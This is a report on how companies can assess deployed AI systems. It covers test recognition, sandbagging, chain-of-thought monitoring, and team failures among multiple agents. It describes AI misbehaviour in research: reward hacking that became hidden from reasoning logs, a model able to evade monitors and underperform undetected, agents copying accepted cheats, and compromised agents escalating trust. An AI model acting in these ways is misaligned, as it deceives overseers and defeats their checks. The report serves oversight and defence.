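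Microsoft's guidance on planning red teaming for language models covers both the model and the application built on it. It advises teams to record which version of the system they tested and, if it wasn't the live product, to consider repeating the work on the live version in a later round. Testing under these realistic conditions should make a test harder for the model to recognise, though that may not be why Microsoft recommends it. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking.

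In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the "red team" built models that hid their abilities. MIRI, by contrast, asked NIST for exercises in which the AI system acts as the adversary.

When a supplier says it has red-teamed a model, the customer should ask who played the adversary, what they were trying to make happen, and whether they tested the model alone or the finished product.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

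METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training.

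They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These conclusions are consistent, because a model can have bad tendencies and still lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. But a low-risk judgement based on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. It also depends on accurate capability tests, and sandbagging could make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges among its limitations that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

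Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR had much more access to non-public data for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

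A supplier could accurately summarise either review as "independent experts agreed that the risk was low". A purchasing department that read only that summary would miss the reasons for the conclusion, which affect how long it is likely to hold.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. It still judged the risk of catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Evidence from use made up for some of the weakness in the tests, and a deployer can collect that kind of evidence about its own system.

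### What deployers can do

A deployer can start by making its tests look like real work. The manufacturer could use past claims with their original spelling mistakes and missing attachments, and keep the assistant's normal instructions and tools. A claim from "Test Customer 01" with a purchase date of 1 January 2000 makes the test easy to recognize. The manufacturer would also need to protect customers' personal data in the copy of the system.

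The manufacturer could check its work with a small version of Needham and colleagues' experiment. Staff would mix 50 test claims with 50 recent real ones and ask the model, in a separate session, which are tests. If it classifies about half of the 100 claims correctly, it is probably guessing. If it classifies about 90 correctly, staff should find out how it recognized the tests and fix the problem.

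The company should next compare test results with records of actual use. Suppose the assistant makes 5 mistakes in 500 test claims, and an employee finds 18 in 500 randomly chosen letters from the live system. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The live claims may have been harder, so staff should run the same 500 claims through the test system several times. If the assistant consistently gets them right there, difficulty isn't the explanation, and the company should look for differences between the two systems, including signs that the model recognises the test. The company needs a record of what the assistant read as well as what it did, as it does when investigating a control incident.

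The company should repeat both steps whenever the supplier updates the model, as it would after its own fine-tuning. A contract can require the supplier to give advance notice of updates and keep the old version available for a period. During that period, staff could continue to use the old version while the new one processes live claims without sending anything. The new version would work on genuine claims from the start, although unusual responses from its tools could still reveal that its actions have no effect.

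Finding out why a model behaves differently in tests is mostly a developer's job, because it requires access to the model's internals and training. A developer can also search far more records. After the misconfigured cyber-security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further incidents as serious.

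Customers can ask suppliers for results of this work, such as the share of safety tests in which the model mentioned being tested and its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining tests. A supplier that has never calculated these figures has less reason to be confident in its overall score.

### Why standard tests are still useful

Most AI failures in an ordinary company have nothing to do with a model recognising a test. An assistant that confuses two warranty clauses in use will probably confuse them in testing too. Standard tests find such mistakes cheaply, and staff can repeat them after every change. NIST notes that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

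A failed test is also still useful evidence. If the assistant rejects valid claims even when it may have recognised the test, the manufacturer has little reason to expect it to do better in use. A company that dropped its tests because a model might behave differently during them would release systems with faults that the tests could have found.

The weakness lies in how much a company allows an assistant to do because it passed a test. If the assistant passes the 500-claim test, the manufacturer could let it draft letters for a month while employees check every rejection, and then let it send approvals but not rejections. It would send rejections without review only after its error rate in use had stayed within the limit, and it would lose that permission if the error rate in a later sample exceeded the limit.

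## Explanations, written reasoning and model internals

When a test result may be misleading, a company has reason to examine how the model reached its answers. Most framework measures under headings such as transparency, explainability and interpretability concern explaining decisions to people. In Hung and colleagues' count, federal documents that mention transparency are twice as likely to cover it in detail as documents that mention security are to cover security in detail. Safety researchers, however, use similar words for reading what a model writes while it works and for examining the calculations inside it. Frameworks for deployers contain little about either practice.

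### One rejected claim, three kinds of explanation

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant rejects a customer's claim for a broken pump and writes that the warranty expired in March. This explanation is useful if it is true, clear and specific enough to dispute. Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?* notes that some US laws already require explanations for certain decisions, such as those on credit. The EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

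An investigator might instead read the assistant's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Bengio and colleagues attribute large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models generate such intermediate steps. In the pump case, the assistant might have written that the claim looked borderline and that rejecting it would help meet the refund target. The letter could still be correct about the warranty, but the company would have learned of considerations that the letter left out.

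Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity to work out what the model computes. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. For the pump claim, they might suppress a pattern linked to the refund target and check whether the assistant still rejects the claim.

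### What the frameworks mean

In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, NIST says that transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST's "interpretability" is mostly about explaining decisions to people. Its "explainability" sounds closer to mechanistic interpretability, because it concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation. But NIST suggests managing the risk from a lack of explainability by describing how the system works in terms suited to the reader, so a clear two-page description from the supplier might be enough.

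ISO uses the terms differently from NIST. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, uses "explainability" to mean expressing the important factors behind a result, which it treats as the answer to "why". A company that follows both should therefore write down what it means by each term.

NIST's earlier report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published in final form in September 2021, includes a stricter requirement called "explanation accuracy", which means that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The AI RMF refers readers to that report but doesn't repeat the principle in its own explainability section. The principle matters more for language models than for older systems because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision.

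NIST's Generative AI Profile is more technical, and one of its suggested actions lists methods for estimating how much each part of an input influenced the output. Most need access to the model's internals, but a company that rents its model can use one of them, counterfactual prompts. For example, the manufacturer could change only the purchase date in a claim and see whether the decision changes.

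The transparency controls in ISO/IEC 42001 cover documentation for users, communication about incidents and information for other interested parties. A separate control requires the organisation to record event logs while the system is in use and to decide when else to record them. The organisation decides what the logs contain, so it can include or omit the model's reasoning.

OWASP focuses mainly on tracing actions. Its February 2025 list of threats to agents includes "Repudiation and Untraceability", where a company can't establish what an agent did because the logs are poor. Its later entry on misplaced trust describes convincing explanations as a possible danger.

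Google's guidance on agent security comes closest to reflecting researchers' interest in written reasoning. It recommends logging an agent's inputs, tools, outputs and, ideally, intermediate reasoning steps. None of these frameworks requires mechanistic interpretability.

### Why written reasoning can reveal trouble

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. It had about 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The paper recommended supplementing existing safety methods with automated monitors that read models' reasoning and flag suspicious cases.

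Part of the argument rests on how most current models work. A model passes text through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To start a new round of calculation from a late layer's result, the model has to write text and read it back in. The chain of thought therefore works like the paper a person uses for long division. A model can do short calculations without it, but sufficiently long ones have to pass through the text.

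Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency useful but less dependable, because training can change it.

Developers often reward only the final answer when they train reasoning models, so the reasoning can contain things that a model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues give examples from earlier research, including "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A sentence like the second could help an investigator tell a prompt injection from a control incident, which they can't do from an action log alone.

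Models' written reasoning is often incomplete, however. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Following a hint takes little calculation, so the models had little need to write it down. Anthropic cites this research as a reason to treat reasoning transcripts cautiously in its own investigations.

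A suspicious passage is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean transcript. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning omits the relevant information, nobody can understand it, or the monitor understands it but reaches the wrong conclusion. A company can buy a better monitor, but it still can't recover information the model didn't write down.

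### An accidental penalty

Korbak and colleagues warned that training a model to make its reasoning look better could make the reasoning less informative. Google later found an example in its records, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

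According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions during the run, while terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who searched the logs for those terms would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

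To see what this does to a log, suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model would be cheating more often, and the number of hacks missing from the log would have quadrupled. A reviewer who read every line of reasoning and recognised every hack mentioned in it would still report a 10 per cent improvement.

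In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often Gemini cheats in customers' systems. But the run shows that a log can become less informative while appearing to improve. Dragan and Popa cited the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

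A deployer can't detect this kind of change from its logs, because they don't record how the developer trained the model. Developers can overlook related problems too. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

### Reasoning that stays inside the model

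Monitoring can also become less effective without any penalty. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the decline serious.

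The cause was still in dispute at the time. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra used a design called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning out of natural language. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited visibility. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". Both men had co-written the 2025 position paper, which warned about designs of this kind. A model that can do longer calculations internally has less need to write them down.

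OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose one model misbehaves in 20 tasks and a monitor flags 18 of them, while its successor misbehaves in 15 and the monitor flags nine. The number of flags would halve even though misbehaviour fell by only a quarter. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests in which it was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions.

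These problems limit how much developers can rely on monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what it would take to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, mainly on monitored reasoning. Developers would have to keep the reasoning readable and establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe through unwritten reasoning alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training can make reasoning more useful to monitors, even in models where that usefulness had declined, but it is unclear whether the improvement would survive further training.

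### Evidence from a model's internals

Researchers can sometimes check a model's behaviour without relying on what it writes. Anthropic did this in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had done well on alignment tests but often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic needed to know whether it had done well because it recognised the tests.

Its researchers identified activation patterns associated with artificial or suspicious situations, some of which had become stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved more in some tests, though generally no more than earlier Claude models. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the improvement in behaviour. Counting how often the model mentioned being tested would have missed any unspoken recognition.

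The experiment answered a narrow question and didn't establish that the model was safe. Its conclusion depends on whether the researchers correctly identified what the patterns represent, and suppressing a pattern can affect the model in other ways.

Developers differ in how much they use such methods. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card, reports that OpenAI was using no other technique of this kind to back up its reading of the model's reasoning, although it was investing more in alternatives. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. According to Axios, one possibility is activation monitoring, which would look for warning signs in a model's internal activity as it runs.

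### What a customer receives

Most deployers can do much less. OpenAI has withheld raw reasoning from customers since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic and Google began providing summaries instead of full reasoning. None of the three gives ordinary customers access to the activations of its closed models.

A summary is a weak substitute for an investigation. If the warranty assistant writes 3,000 words about a claim and mentions the refund target once, a 100-word summary could easily omit it, and the manufacturer has no original to compare the summary with. The supplier may see much more. OpenAI, for example, monitors for signs of misalignment whenever external users run Astra with tools. The supplier might therefore flag the manufacturer's account without the manufacturer knowing.

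However, Korbak and colleagues point out that giving every customer a model's full reasoning may put pressure on the developer to train that reasoning to look safe, to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. Such training could cause the same problem as Google's accidental penalty. They made no recommendation either way. Giving independent evaluators access may provide much of the benefit with less of this pressure.

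The manufacturer could avoid the problem of access by running a model with openly published weights on its own servers, where it could keep all of the reasoning and record the activations. It could also track whether the reasoning was getting harder to use. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to score reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A sharp fall in either score after an update would be a reason to investigate, but high scores wouldn't rule out an unstated motive.

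However, few manufacturers employ anyone who can use that access to interpret activations. Research tools made for one model may not work on another. Published weights also don't show whether the developer penalised the model's reasoning during training.

A company that trains an open model further could repeat Google's accident. Suppose the manufacturer has a second model grade the assistant's work, and the grader can read the assistant's reasoning. If the grader marks down any mention of refund targets, the assistant may simply learn to stop mentioning them. The manufacturer can avoid this by showing the grader only the final answer, and an auditor can check what the grader received for a sample of training examples.

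### Three possible controls

Deployers can't repair a model's reasoning, but they can preserve what they receive and ask suppliers about the rest.

| Possible control | What an auditor could check | Closest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reasoning or summary with each logged action, where the supplier provides it | A sample of actions, each with its input, reasoning and model version | Google recommends logging reasoning as an ideal. ISO/IEC 42001 requires event logs but leaves their contents to the organisation |
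| A contract clause on what reasoning the customer receives, who monitors it, and when the supplier must report a flag | The clause and any reports under it | NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests clauses on serious incidents, but not on reasoning |
| Notice when training has put pressure on the reasoning, or when it has become harder to read | A statement from the supplier for each model version | The EU's code of practice covers part of this, but the notice goes to a regulator |

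The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. These do not include reasoning that a supplier withholds.

The code in the last row is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers much of the research. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office about changes that affect how well their safety measures work, such as less legible reasoning. They must also describe the limits of those measures, for instance if training on examples of bad behaviour has made later instances harder to identify. This comes close to requiring them to report what Google found. Independent evaluators get access to chains of thought where available, and evaluation teams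 get access to activations where appropriate.

For the developers it covers, the code comes close to adopting the finding that readable reasoning is useful but fragile. The European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. These developers send their reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chapter gives a manufacturer that rents one of these models no right to learn that the model's reasoning has become harder to read. In the frameworks that deployers use, the finding is at most mentioned, and only in Google's advice on logging.

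A company that keeps reasoning logs should restrict access to them, since they may contain customers' personal data. It should also choose some cases for review at random, without looking at the reasoning. Reviewers who examined only the cases where Google's model mentioned a shortcut would have missed all 46 unmentioned hacks in the example above. They could still find such problems by comparing the finished work with the task, or a rejected claim with the warranty.

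## Failures that arise among several agents

Checking one model's answers or reasoning can miss problems that appear only when several agents work together. Companies often divide a job among agents, for example one that plans, several that carry out the steps and one that checks the result. Each agent may pass its own tests while the group fails, because errors spread from one agent to the next, agents copy each other, or no agent is responsible for the whole job. Framework writers have covered the spread of errors fairly well but have hardly addressed copying or responsibility.

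### A chain of agents

Suppose the manufacturer replaces its warranty assistant with four agents. One reads the claim, one finds the relevant clause, one decides and one writes the letter. Each makes a mistake on 2 per cent of claims, so each passes its test against the company's limit of 3 per cent per agent. If the mistakes are independent, any one of them makes the letter wrong, and no agent corrects another, then 7.8 per cent of letters (1 − 0.98^4) will be wrong, more than twice the limit for a single agent.

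The manufacturer then adds two reviewing agents, each of which caught 90 per cent of wrong letters in tests. How much they help depends on whether the agents' errors are correlated, meaning that the agents tend to make mistakes on the same claims.

| How the errors are related | Wrong drafts per 10,000 claims | Wrong letters sent after both reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 776 | 8 |
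| The two reviewers miss the same errors | 776 | 78 |
| All six agents go wrong on the same claims | 200 | 200 |

The last case has the fewest wrong drafts but the most wrong letters. Suppose all six agents run on the same model, which misreads a date format that appears on 2 per cent of claims. The four drafting agents then make errors in the same 200 letters instead of different ones, but the reviewers misread the dates too and approve all 200. The reviewers' 90 per cent score came from tests with other kinds of error. A reviewer running on another developer's model might help, and so would ordinary software that checks dates.

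Identical agents can also perform worse as a group when they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. When they all picked the service that had just worked, the other went unused, and the group completed fewer jobs than it would have if each agent had chosen at random with suitable odds.

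The arrangement of the agents also matters. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises MAS-FIRE, a study in which researchers deliberately introduced faults into teams of agents. Teams arranged in a straight chain were extremely vulnerable, while those that revisited earlier work did much better. On a fault called blind trust, GPT-5 scored 6.3 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 per cent, which Meiklejohn attributes to GPT-5's strict compliance. An agent that follows instructions closely may do its own task well but be bad at questioning another agent's output.

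### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems, which have faulty tests that honest code can't pass. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

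Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The label explains part of this. When lone agents were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no one else do it. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, even though it contradicted their instructions. A teammate's cheat also showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't.

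Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Following a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one recorded as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

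These rates don't apply to every model or task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company shouldn't assume that one supplier's models are immune. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

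Vaid suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted. Starting a new session for each task may also help. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

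### When safety is nobody's task

The agents in Vaid's experiments broke a rule, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams that became less safe while every agent did roughly what it was told. In one task, agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

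The goals conflicted by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the lowest possible average cost per patient was $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

In one version of the test, a single agent wrote software to detect sepsis. In the other, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one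 agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could act. The coders were less likely to test the complete system, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across the five models, a single agent's software caught an estimated 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points.

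That is good evidence but not proof of the cause. A language model identified these behaviours from transcripts after being given each run's result, which could have influenced its judgements even though it had to quote evidence. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well in the news task.

The team tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. Giving one coder that responsibility and the power to change any file worked better. Having the project manager write a safety specification before dividing the work also worked better, though by a smaller margin.

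| Change to the team | Estimated gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

Each remedy alone worked better for some models than for others. In the sepsis task, only the two together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Using both closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, so other developers' models may respond differently.

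### When each user has an agent

The agents in a company may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user has their own agent. It uses five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings.

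The single agent did better than the teams in every setting. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 30 per cent for teams that could exchange messages and 7 per cent for teams that couldn't. Larger teams also had more passive members. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

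The best remedy varied with the setting. A lead agent helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders, where agents often placed the order before reading a message that affected it. When Opus 5 orders that had gone wrong were rerun, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent without the block. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. A framework that required every team to have a lead would therefore fix some of these failures and miss others.

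### Insecure messages or group behaviour

Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) is one of two entries on this subject in OWASP's list for agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes it as the risk that an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents. In its example, an attacker registers a fake agent by copying a real one's description, and other agents send it privileged instructions. The main remedies are signed messages and mutual authentication, in which each agent proves its identity to the other.

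These measures would have helped little in the three studies. The cheat in Vaid's record appeared as a teammate's work, and a signature would only have confirmed who wrote it. ASI07 also mentions checking the meaning of messages, which could help if a company checked for rule-breaking as well as tampering.

Cascading Failures (ASI08) is broader, covering a single fault that spreads through connected agents, whether or not an attacker caused it. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, leading other agents to shut down parts of the network. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* lists ten preventive measures, including isolating agents, limiting how fast they can act, and installing circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically when something goes wrong. An inspector can check that these measures exist and test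 whether they work. OWASP has therefore adopted the finding that errors spread along a chain.

ASI08 helps less with copying and responsibility. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* reports that OWASP recommends "checkpoints, governance agents, or human review" before high-risk output goes further. A governance agent at a checkpoint could stop a cheat from reaching customers. But Vaid's reviewer did much the same job, and agents still copied what it rejected. None of SecureFlag's ten measures makes one agent responsible for the safety of the whole result.

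The other frameworks have less to offer:

| Text | What it covers | Group behaviour without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's planned control overlay for multi-agent systems | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | NIST has not yet published controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Impact assessment and assigned responsibilities in general | Covered only if the company chooses to include it |
| Microsoft's 2026 additions to its list of agent failures | Agents that lie about their identity or permissions | Absent |

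NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed the multi-agent overlay as a proposed use case in October 2026. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the overlay's subject as agents that "operate cooperatively", which fits the sepsis team but not agents that compete for a budget on behalf of different users. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that requirements like ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment give evaluators little guidance on what to measure. A company could assess each of its agents separately without ever assessing the team.

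Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failures in June, after a year of red teaming. One is "inter-agent trust escalation", where a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have and the agent in charge accepts the claim. Microsoft recommends verifying agents' identities cryptographically. All seven additions concern attacks or leaks of information that help attackers, probably because the evidence came from red teams. Red teams play attackers, so they are unlikely to find failures that involve no attacker, such as a team of honest agents never testing its combined work.

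### A role and a document

The remedy that worked best for the sepsis team would be easy to write as a control. A company would name one agent in each team as safety lead and require a written safety specification before the work is divided. The lead would test the complete system before release. An auditor could check the lead's instructions and permissions, the date of the specification and the test results. The auditor could also test the lead by planting a fault that no single agent's task covers, such as two warranty agents using different date formats.

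The lead in the experiment could change any file, which conflicts with least privilege because an attacker who hijacked the lead would control everything the team produced. A company could instead let the lead read everything and block a release, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this. They did test a rule that coders must report safety concerns to the project manager, who could read but not edit files, and it didn't close the gap. A company that gives its lead narrower powers should therefore check that the role still works.

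This control is missing more because the research is new than because the control is hard to implement. The studies appeared in late 2026, after OWASP's list and Microsoft's update, so neither could have used them. The control needs little new software and no access to a model's weights. The same is true of hidden tests and of making agents read their messages before they act.

But the general problem was known by 1968, when psychologists described diffusion of responsibility among people. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) presented teams of agents mainly as a source of "new attack surfaces". Later that year, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identified failures the guide had missed, including reasoning that breaks down between planning and executing agents, and secret coordination that emerges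 among agents. Framework writers knew that groups could fail in other ways before they had a tested remedy to recommend, and their focus on attackers probably delayed them too. Novelty will be a weaker excuse if the next editions still leave out group behaviour.

Difficulty is a better explanation when the agents belong to different companies. The manufacturer can appoint a lead for its own agents, but not for a group that includes its customers' and suppliers' agents. Paliskara and colleagues note that a lead may not be available in systems that arise without a central designer. A shared platform could still enforce some rules, such as requiring agents to read messages before placing an order.

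NIST's overlay would be a natural place for the control within one company, but its planned focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability may be too narrow. For example, a team of agents can miss patients with sepsis without leaking records, corrupting data or going offline.

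## Standards written with safety researchers

Security specialists wrote much of the existing guidance on teams of agents, which helps explain its focus on attackers. Safety researchers have also drafted guidance, which covers sandbagging, resistance to shutdown and other findings that the better-known frameworks mostly leave out. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and much of it is for developers. Researchers also can't write a checkable control for a problem that nobody knows how to test for.

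### Risks that nobody can measure yet

In January 2025, a research centre at UC Berkeley published the latest version of its guidance for developers of the largest models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The profile keeps the structure of NIST's AI RMF and adds detail under its headings. This version adds material on sandbagging in tests for hazardous capabilities, models' awareness of their situation, and the possibility that a backdoor in a model can't be removed. The material on backdoors is close to the result of *Sleeper Agents*, which OWASP turned mainly into supply-chain measures.

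One of the profile's minimum steps is to track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured". Barrett and colleagues give data poisoning and badly specified objectives as examples. NIST's framework already had an item under Measure for risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques, and the Berkeley team specified which risks belong there. NIST's own Generative AI Profile, by contrast, excluded speculative risks.

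A developer could satisfy this step with a risk register that lists, for each such risk, a dated entry, the person responsible, and what the company has observed since the last review, all of which an auditor can check. However, a developer could also pass by writing "misaligned goals: no method available, no change" every quarter. Under another minimum step, developers are supposed to update their risk work before each decision to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. This makes the entry more useful, because whoever approves a release would at least have a list of the unmeasured risks.

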